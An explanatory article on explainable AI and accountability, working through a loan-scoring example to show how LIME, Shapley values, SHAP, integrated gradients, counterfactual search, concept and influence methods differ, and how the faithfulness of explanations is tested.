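# Explainable AI and accountability: what explanations of AI decisions can and cannot support

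## What does it mean to explain an AI system's decision, and why is it said to matter?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a given output. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses "explainability" for the goal, the degree to which a person can understand the reasons behind a system's decisions, and "XAI" for the methods that produce explanations a person can follow. Much of the interest in the field comes from areas such as lending, medicine and criminal justice, where AI systems now directly affect people's lives, and from a common view that nobody can oversee, challenge or answer for a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

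A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank scores her application with a machine-learning model, a program that derives its own rule from past data, in this case old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Her score falls below the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses her.

Someone refused a bank loan by an AI system will want to know what in her file counted against her. If she accepts the refusal and asks what she would have to change to get a loan next year, she is looking for recourse. She may instead want to contest the decision because she thinks the bank got it wrong, perhaps because her record contains someone else's missed payments. She may also wonder why the bank uses such a system at all. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI expertise need to know about algorithmic decisions that could affect them, draws attention to this question of intention,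 which an account of how the model calculated its result would leave out.

The loan officer, if he can overrule the score, needs to know whether this application is one on which the model tends to go wrong, so that he can judge when to trust it. The developer cares less about this applicant than about what the model has learned from the data in general. One image classifier learned to recognise pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them, and a lending model could rely on an equally accidental pattern in the bank's records. The regulator learns little from a single refusal. She wants to know how the system treats applicants as a group, and she wants documents that show whether the bank complies with the law.

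*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), uses a review of European legal texts to identify four audiences for explanations: data science teams, human operators, affected persons, and a group made up of regulators, judges and auditors. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) instead treats theorists and ethicists as two separate communities, and puts the people who operate a system in the same "user" community as the people it decides about. That user community seems too broad for the loan case, since the officer and the applicant want the explanation for different purposes.

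An explanation that suits one audience can fail another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that an auditor may demand a rigour and formality that conflict with the simplicity an end user wants. CERRE describes a similar trade-off within a single explanation, where simplifying it makes it easier to understand but leaves out details, some of which may matter to somebody. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), researchers often developed explanation algorithms with no particular use in mind, or mainly to help developers and other researchers inspect models, so it is unclear how well those algorithms serve anyone else.

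### Black boxes and readable models

A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because a company keeps the model secret as commercial property or because the model is too complex to understand even with full access. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Ed Felten. A court can order a company to disclose a secret model, but disclosure does not make a neural network with millions of numerical weights comprehensible. Explanation methods are mostly a response to this problem of complexity.

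The opposite of a black box is an interpretable model, one simple enough by design for a person to follow its whole decision rule. Short decision trees are one example and linear models another. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write the linear model in its general form as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the case, each k is the weight on that fact, and a₀ is a constant starting value. An invented bank might use

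score = 400 + 0.05 × monthly income − 60 × missed payments + 4 × years in current job

and lend to anyone who scores 500 or more. An applicant with a monthly income of 3,000, two missed payments and five years in her job scores 400 + 150 − 120 + 20 = 450, and the bank refuses her. Anyone with a pencil can see what happened. The missed payments cost her 120 points, and with one fewer she would have scored 510 and got the loan.

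Mumuni and Mumuni note that even a linear model's weights don't adequately show what each input contributes when the inputs move together, as income and years in a job may well do. A linear model with thousands of inputs is also not readable in any useful sense.

The usual reason for a bank to use a more complex model than the loan formula is accuracy. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe a tension in which the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. They illustrate it with a graph they call notional, meaning that the curve does not plot measurements. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a similar tension but add that simple models perform competitively on simpler problems. Some evidence suggests that work on explanation can also raise accuracy. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports on a technique that compares the evidence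 behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence from its training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The technique adds an explanation algorithm to a deep network, so the result does not show whether a model as simple as the loan formula could match the network.

A model that nobody can read can instead be given a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model has produced it. Some methods score how much each input contributed to the output, and others look for a change in the input that would have changed the output. Mumuni and Mumuni say that most explainable AI techniques are post-hoc, and warn that their explanations may not follow the model's true rationale.

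Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why this applicant scored 450. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, such as how much missed payments matter across all applicants. The loan formula provides both, because the formula itself is the global explanation and putting the woman's numbers into it gives the local one. With a black box, a bank could publish an accurate general description of its system and still be unable to tell the woman why it refused her.

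### Two distinctions that are easy to lose

An explanation can be convincing without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation came from a separate program that learned to imitate explanations written by people, it could read very well and have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, presumably because a judge with no explanation would at least know that she lacked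 one.

The other distinction is between the cause of a decision, which is whatever produced it, and its justification, which is a reason that makes it acceptable. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating infections, could show the cause of its advice without justifying it. Under one of its rules, which Mueller and colleagues quote, a patient's infection might be fungal if the patient lived in California's San Joaquin Valley. A doctor who asked could see that this rule had fired, which was an accurate account of the cause. But MYCIN's model of disease contained nothing about how living in the valley leads to an infection, so the doctor could not learn from the program why the rule was a good one. In the loan case, the bank may be able to show beyond doubt that the applicant's postcode lowered her score, but whether a postcode is an acceptable ground for refusing someone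 a loan is a moral question that further study of the model will not answer.

### From expert systems to deep learning

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reasoned with rules supplied by human specialists. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) counts it among the first systems to offer computer-based explanations. A doctor could ask "why" or "how" and get back the chain of inferences behind the advice. By the mid-1980s researchers had decided that playing back a chain of rules was not enough, because the text could be accurate and still not tell users what they wanted to know. They began to build systems that took account of the user's goals and knowledge. Then expert systems lost favour, and little new research was done from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, a period Mueller and colleagues call the "Explainability Winter". Deep learning, which trains neural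 networks with many layers, ended it. These networks performed far better than the old rule-based programs but had no readable rules to play back, so researchers turned to building simpler models that approximate the original. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) argue in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* that this is why the most popular methods often lack rigorous guarantees. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year XAI programme with eleven teams working on methods and a twelfth on the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies, by Turek's count, and it ended in 2021 without a universal solution. Mueller and colleagues, who wrote their review for the programme, had expected the new systems to have trouble producing even the kind of explanation that researchers had found inadequate in the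 early 1980s.

### The argument for explainability

DARPA's reasons for wanting explanations were mainly practical. Its programme aimed to help users understand a system, trust it appropriately and manage it effectively. Writers on ethics and law want more from explanations. Together, their reasons and DARPA's form roughly the following argument.

1. People who use an AI system can catch its anomalous answers only if they know why it answered as it did.
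2. People affected by a decision can seek recourse or contest it only if they know the reasons for it.
3. Holding someone to account for a decision, and judging whether it was ethically right, also require reasons.
4. Current explanation methods do not reliably supply those reasons.

If all of this is true, people cannot count on being able to catch errors in a black-box system's decisions, challenge those decisions, hold anyone to account for them or judge them.

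The words "only if" make this stronger than what many advocates claim. Mumuni and Mumuni, for instance, write that explanations can help establish why a model failed and whether someone's error or negligence caused the failure, which means only that explanations are useful. One reliable way to catch errors without knowing the reasons for them would refute the claim about anomalies above, but not this milder one.

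The claim that explanations help people catch anomalies can be tested by having people use a system that sometimes errs, giving explanations to only some of them, and counting the errors they catch. DARPA planned similar evaluations, in which people would do the same task with explanations, with partial explanations, without explanations, and with a standard system that could not produce them.

The claim about recourse and contestation is partly empirical and partly moral. Whether the loan applicant can in practice get a refusal overturned without knowing the reasons for it is a factual question, and the answer may differ between banks and countries. The claim that the bank ought to leave her able to do so is moral, and it is why the facts about her chances matter so much. CERRE treats explainability as a means of strengthening human control and human rights, not as something that deserves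 protection in its own right. On that view, an explanation that did not help her challenge the bank would lose much of its point, however accurate it was.

Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. By definition, then, it requires reasons of some sort, but it is an open question whether those reasons must describe what happened inside the model or justify the bank's decision to rely on it. That is largely a moral question. So is the question about ethical judgement, because no experiment could settle whether a decision can be right when nobody can give the reasons for it.

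The argument also uses "reasons" in two senses. The loan officer needs to know what caused the score to catch an anomaly, but a regulator also needs a justification to hold the bank to account. Explanation methods aim to identify causes, so even a perfectly faithful method would not provide the justification.

The claim that current methods fall short is also empirical, though it depends on a standard that somebody has to choose. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it, so they use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to another, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the concern that rewarding language models for answers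 people prefer may work against true explanations of those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever build a strictly faithful method, and they would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. How faithful is enough probably depends on who is asking. A developer looking for a fault can tolerate a method that sometimes misleads her because she can run it on a thousand cases and look for a pattern, whereas the applicant has only one refusal and one explanation, and usually cannot check whether that explanation is right.

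## How do the standard explanation methods work?

Most standard explanation methods study how a trained model's output depends on its input, without changing the model. The methods make different comparisons, so two correct calculations can attribute the same loan refusal to different facts. This can happen even when the lending rule has only two inputs.

Suppose a lender records whether an applicant has a steady income (J = 1 if she does, 0 if not) and whether her debt is low (L = 1 if it is, 0 if not). The lender computes

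score = 30 + 20J + 10L + 30JL

and approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The last term adds 30 points only for applicants who have both a steady income and low debt. Because of it, neither fact has a fixed worth. Low debt is worth 10 points to someone without a steady income and 40 points to someone with one. Only four kinds of applicant are possible.

| | High debt (L = 0) | Low debt (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
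| No steady income (J = 0) | 30 | 40 |
| Steady income (J = 1) | 50 | 90 |

The applicant has a steady income and high debt, so she scores 50 and the lender refuses her. This rule is simple enough to understand without an explanation method, which makes it easy to check what each method would report if the rule were hidden in a black box.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses a simple, readable model to approximate how the black box behaves on inputs close to a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

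1. Describe the case in parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a picture.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

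In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where f is the black box, x the original case, z an altered copy, and z′ the description of that copy in recognisable parts. D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which for text and images amounts to a cap on the number of parts in the explanation.

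LIME shows which parts of an input matter most to the model for inputs like that one. It requires running the model on chosen inputs but not seeing inside it, so an outsider with enough queries could use it on a bank's secret model. The time it takes depends on how fast the model runs. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, and one from a large image network in about ten minutes.

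The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME exposed a problem that was not visible from the accuracy figure. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

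For the refused applicant, a simplified LIME can use all four possible applicants as its samples. Suppose her own case has weight 1, the two applicants who differ from her in one fact have weight ½ each, and the one who differs in both has weight ¼. The best-fitting linear model then gives 30 points each to a steady income and low debt. With equal weights on all four, it gives 35 to income and 25 to debt. As the weights on the other three applicants shrink towards zero, the coefficients approach 20 for income and 40 for debt. So the choice of σ, which the user makes rather than the lender, can decide whether income or debt looks more important.

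The version with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ also puts the applicant's own score at about 53 instead of 50, because no linear model can reproduce a bonus that depends on two facts together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so nonlinear near a case that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the samples and showing the user that figure. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can express. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an explanation made of picture patches cannot give the reason, because the tone is in every patch.

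### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they are a way of dividing the cost of a shared service among the people who use it. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as the people and the output as the cost. They start from some reference case and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, in a random order, noting how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The formula is

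φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, and the sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out input i. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are switched, so the second bracket is the change from switching i as well. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

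The formula does not settle what value an unswitched input should have. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study the simplest answer, which is to take it from a baseline, a single reference input x′:

v(S) = f(x_S ; x′_{N∖S})

Shapley values calculated this way add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, so they explain why she scored 50 rather than the baseline score.

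Two inputs can be switched in only two orders. The baseline here is someone with no steady income and low debt, who scores 40. Switching income first raises the score from 40 to 90, and switching debt then lowers it to 50. Switching debt first lowers the score from 40 to 30, and switching income then raises it to 50. Income adds 50 points in one order and 20 in the other, an average of +35. Debt subtracts 40 and 10, an average of −25. The next table adds the results for two other baselines.

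| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steady income, high debt (0,0) | 30 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Steady income, low debt (1,1) | 90 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| No steady income, low debt (0,1) | 40 | +35 | −25 | +10 |

Every row is correct. With (0,0) as the baseline, debt gets zero because the applicant and the baseline both have high debt, so switching between their values changes nothing. With (1,1), income gets zero for the same reason. But the lender could truthfully send her either the top row, in which her debt plays no part, or the middle row, in which only her debt matters.

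A common baseline is the input in which everything is zero. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (2022) warns that this can produce odd results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, as the loan rule shows. Suppose the lender had recorded high debt as 1 and low debt as 0, and had rewritten the formula to match. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but the all-zeros baseline would now be someone with no steady income and low debt. The applicant's attributions would change from +20 and 0 to +35 and −25.

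Averaging results over several baselines avoids dependence on any one of them, and *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes this as common practice. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the averages are +13.75 for income and −16.25 for debt, measured from a mean score of 52.5. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also favours starting from the average output, calling it more intuitive than an arbitrary reference input. However, a refused applicant may care about the cut-off rather than the average. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that users should be able to set the baseline at a chosen output value when a decision depends on that value. Here it would be 60, a score that no possible applicant receives.

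Sundararajan and Najmi think the baseline should depend on who wants the explanation. For someone refused a loan, they suggest a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age, so that only things she can change receive attributions. This seems sensible for the applicant, but it would be a bad choice for a regulator who wants to know whether age lowered the score, since age would always get an attribution of zero.

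### SHAP

SHAP, or SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the best-known way of applying Shapley values to models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replace the single baseline with an expected output:

v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S ]

This is the average output over cases that share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. The attributions then show how the prediction moves from the average over everyone to this applicant's output as her details become known. Calculating them requires query access to the model and background data to average over.

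Lundberg and Lee also tried to show that Shapley values are the only reasonable choice among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions. They set out the following requirements.

- Local accuracy: the contributions and the starting value add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent gets no contribution.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

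According to their theorem, only Shapley values satisfy all of these. LIME generally does not, as the surrogate that scored the applicant at 53 instead of 50 shows. But LIME becomes a way of calculating Shapley values if the user drops the complexity penalty and weights the altered copies by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

where M is the number of inputs, |z′| is how many of them the copy keeps, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many. Copies that keep almost all the inputs, or almost none, get the most weight. Lundberg and Lee call this method Kernel SHAP. Its main use is to save computation. An exact calculation covers every combination of inputs, which for thirty inputs means more than a billion, while Kernel SHAP estimates all the contributions together from a sample.

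Some types of model allow shortcuts. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. In the earlier linear loan formula, two missed payments at 60 points each lower the applicant's score by 120 points compared with a clean record. If the average applicant has missed half a payment, her SHAP value for missed payments is −60 × (2 − 0.5) = −90. The two figures differ because they use different baselines, so even a model that anyone can read does not have one correct set of attributions.

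Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the theorem does not single out one method. It applies only once somebody has chosen v, and different choices of v can give very different Shapley values. They also give a counterexample to the theorem itself. If the inputs are always switched in the same order, the contributions meet all of Lundberg and Lee's requirements but are not Shapley values.

They also object that the expected-output version can credit an input that the model never uses. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten inputs, and the model used only three. SHAP-style values based on the training data gave non-zero credit to the other seven, while the single-baseline version gave them zero. This happens because inputs in real data are correlated, so learning the value of one changes the expected output even if the model ignores that input. A regulator checking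 whether a lender's model used a forbidden input could easily draw the wrong conclusion from such values.

The single-baseline version has a drawback too, because it mixes one person's details with another's and may produce a combination that no real person has. A model's output for an impossible applicant is not obviously a good guide to how it treats real ones. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists a further option, filling in the missing inputs according to their causal relations, but the user then needs to know those relations. The practical choice is between describing the model's behaviour on artificial cases and describing what can be learned from the inputs in real ones.

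### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as each input changes slightly. Training a neural network already involves calculating gradients, so anyone with full access to a network can get them cheaply. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used them to explain image classifiers. If S is the network's score for a class such as "dog" and I₀ is the picture, they calculate

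w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

and show the size of w at each pixel as brightness. The bright pixels in the resulting saliency map are the ones where a slight change would affect the score most. One backward pass through the network is enough to produce the map. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network whose training included no information about where the objects were.

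A gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to the input. If J and L could take values between 0 and 1, the gradient at the applicant's position would be 20 for income and 40 for debt, the same figures that LIME approaches as its neighbourhood shrinks. Practitioners often multiply the gradient by the value of the input, which here leaves income at 20 but reduces debt from twice that figure to 0, because her L is 0.

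Gradients can also miss an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, a lender's model might stop raising an applicant's score once income passes a certain level, and a saliency map would then give no weight to a well-paid applicant's income. LIME can fail here too if all its altered copies of the input lie on the flat part.

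Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice the user takes small steps along the line, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies by the total change in the input. In the flat-output example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the input's change of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1.

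Like Shapley values, the scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum, and found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5% of that difference. For pictures, they use an all-black image as the baseline. The method needs gradients, so it cannot explain a collection of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

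Developers can use integrated gradients to find faults in a network. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they called for, the method showed that the word "charles" pushed the network towards expecting a yes or no. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions. This looked wrong and led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and pairs of atoms.

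For the loan rule, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for all the baselines in the table above. They can differ when inputs combine in other ways. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case being explained. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that equals 1, because it is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have been switched to their actual values. The researchers say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

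Integrated gradients is based on axioms because its developers could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. They claimed it was the only method that satisfied their axioms, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples. They instead prove that the method is unique under each of four different sets of axioms. These proofs give a user a reason to prefer the method only if the user accepts one of those sets.

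### Counterfactual search

A refused applicant may have little interest in how her 50 points divide up. She may simply want to know what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her, for example, that she was refused because her income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 she would have been approved. To find such a statement, they look for an altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x and gets the desired output y′:

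arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises missing the desired output, and d penalises distance from the real applicant. The search starts with a modest λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical distance of people in the data from the median. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 in income count for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

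The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. With the distance above, it left every student's grade average alone and changed the exam score. For the Black students in the examples, it also changed their race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race alone is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to reach a different result.

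Their search uses gradients, so the lender would normally run it, but the applicant needs to see nothing of the model. With a rule as small as the one in the example, anyone who can query it can simply try every change. If the applicant had no steady income, her score would fall to 30. If her debt were low, it would rise to 90 and the lender would approve her. (The squared term needs some care here. With a target score of exactly 60, it would prefer her present 50 to 90, because 50 is closer, so the target has to be approval itself.)

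Changing debt alone therefore reverses the decision, even though the attribution against the (0,0) baseline gave debt no weight. These results are consistent because the attribution explains why she scored 20 points more than someone with no steady income and high debt, while the counterfactual explains what kept her from being approved. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) offers a way to make this difference precise. An input is necessary for a result if changing it alone can change the result, and sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the result the same, whatever the values of the other inputs. High debt is necessary for this refusal because changing it alone reverses the decision, and sufficient because nobody with high debt can score more than 50. An applicant could not learn this from the attributions of +20 and 0 alone.

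A decision often has more than one counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues start their search from different random points and keep the different answers, since the smallest change may not be the most useful one. They also treat the inputs as independent, so changing one does not affect the others. They defend this partly on the grounds that an applicant may use a counterfactual to look for mistakes in her file, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the rest. Advising her on what to do next is harder, because actually paying off a debt may change other things the lender records.

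### Concepts and training examples

All of these methods describe a decision in terms of the model's inputs, or groups of them. That works for income and debt but less well for a photograph, since no single pixel means anything to a person. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method for measuring whether a concept such as "striped" affects a network's decisions. The user runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network. At a chosen layer, a simple classifier learns to separate the network's internal responses to the two sets, which gives a direction that stands for "striped". For each picture of a zebra, TCAV then checks whether moving the network's internal response slightly in that direction would raise the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would.

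The explanation is global because it concerns zebras in general. The method requires access to the network's internal responses and gradients, and it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Even random pictures produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ consistently from one half. The examples that define a concept can also carry other associations. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

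Example-based methods trace a decision back to the data that the model learned from. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so they calculate the effect of giving an example z slightly more weight:

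influence of z on the error at z_test = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example, ∇L measures how that error changes with the model's weights, and H is a matrix of second derivatives that reflects how strongly the rest of the data constrains those weights. The calculation requires both the training data and access to the model's internals, so in most cases only the developer could do it.

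The most influential training examples are not always the most similar ones. In a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found training images of 7s that made the model less likely to recognise another 7. They also checked their estimates for a model of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 most influential training images, one at a time, and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. The theory assumes a simpler error function than deep networks have, but Koh and Liang found the estimates useful for deep networks too.

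A lender could use this method to find the old loans that lowered the applicant's score the most. If a clerk had recorded one of those loans as a default even though the borrower repaid it, the lender would have a reason to doubt the score, and none of the applicant's attributions could have revealed it.

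## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

Unlike the four-applicant loan rule, a black box usually has no ground truth, or known right answer, to check an explanation against. A developer can print every multiplication a neural network performs, but the printout won't show how much the ears mattered in a picture of a dog. Researchers first have to define "mattered", and they don't all define it the same way.

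Many researchers have looked at a few explanations and judged whether they seem right. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) show that this fails because nobody can tell a flawed network from a wrong explanation just by looking. Their example is a network that labels a picture "bird" and a heat map meant to show the regions behind that label. If the heat map covers the bird, the network may be sound and the map accurate, or the network may rely on something else and the map may be wrong about it. If the heat map covers the background, the network may be flawed and the map accurate, or the network may be sound and the map wrong.

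Comparing explanations with expert knowledge has a similar weakness. A radiologist might mark a tumour on a scan while the explanation highlights a different area. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that such a comparison tests the explanation only if the model already tracks what the expert knows about. If the model relies on a hospital's watermark instead of the tumour, a faithful explanation would highlight the watermark and look wrong. Oh and Jin also warn against drawing conclusions about the world from what the model relies on. A perfectly faithful explanation of an accurate disease model could show that the model relies on a certain symptom, but not that the symptom helps cause the disease. Showing that would require outside evidence, such as an experiment.

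### Deleting inputs and planting causes

In a deletion test, a researcher removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. If a saliency map correctly highlights the pixels that made a network label a picture "dog", blacking out those pixels should lower the score for "dog" faster than blacking out pixels at random. The researcher must be able to run the network but does not need to know how it computes the score.

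However, a photograph with blacked-out patches may resemble nothing in the network's training data, so the score may fall because the patches confuse the network rather than because they cover the evidence. Some researchers therefore make the same deletions throughout the training data and train a new network on the altered data. If the new network is just as accurate, the deleted pixels were not essential to the task. But the original network, which is the one being explained, may still have relied on them. If a lender deletes income from its records and retrains its model, the new model may recover much the same information from job titles, and income will look unimportant even if the original model relied on it heavily.

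The researcher also has to replace the deleted inputs with something, so the choice of baseline matters here too. The loan attributions measured from an applicant with no steady income and high debt would pass a deletion test that substituted that applicant's details, but fail one that substituted the details of someone with a steady income and low debt.

Researchers can also create a ground truth by planting a cause. They could stamp a small mark on every dog in the training pictures and on nothing else, train a network, and confirm that its answers change when the mark is removed. A faithful explanation should then highlight the mark. The diabetes model that exposed a weakness in SHAP-style values served as such a test because its developers knew which inputs it ignored. Planted causes give unusually clear answers, but only about models built for the test. A method that finds a conspicuous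 mark may still miss a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single test captures every aspect of faithfulness. A method can pass one test and fail another, so researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is faithful.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to test an explanation without knowing what the correct explanation is. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so it can no longer recognise anything if a researcher replaces them with random numbers. A saliency map, which is meant to show what the network relies on, should then change too. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on anything the network learned.

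They tested Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception v3's weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact.

When the researchers destroyed parts of the network, plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to mark the regions behind a label. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, did not change however much of the network they destroyed. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the results of GradCAM and guided backpropagation, failed in the same way.

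With integrated gradients, a bird's outline was still visible in the map after several stages of randomisation. But when the researchers took account of sign, which separates evidence for a label from evidence against it, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The outline remained because the method multiplies by the difference between the picture and a baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background still looks like a digit in the map. An analyst who judged by eye could accept a map from a network that had learned nothing.

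In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised them. The networks were over 95% accurate on the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed again, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. The researchers compare the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a model trained on those random diagnoses produces the same explanation as one trained on the real diagnoses, the explanation does not show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

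The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network. Edges often outline the main object in a photograph, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on that object can easily mistake the edges for an explanation.

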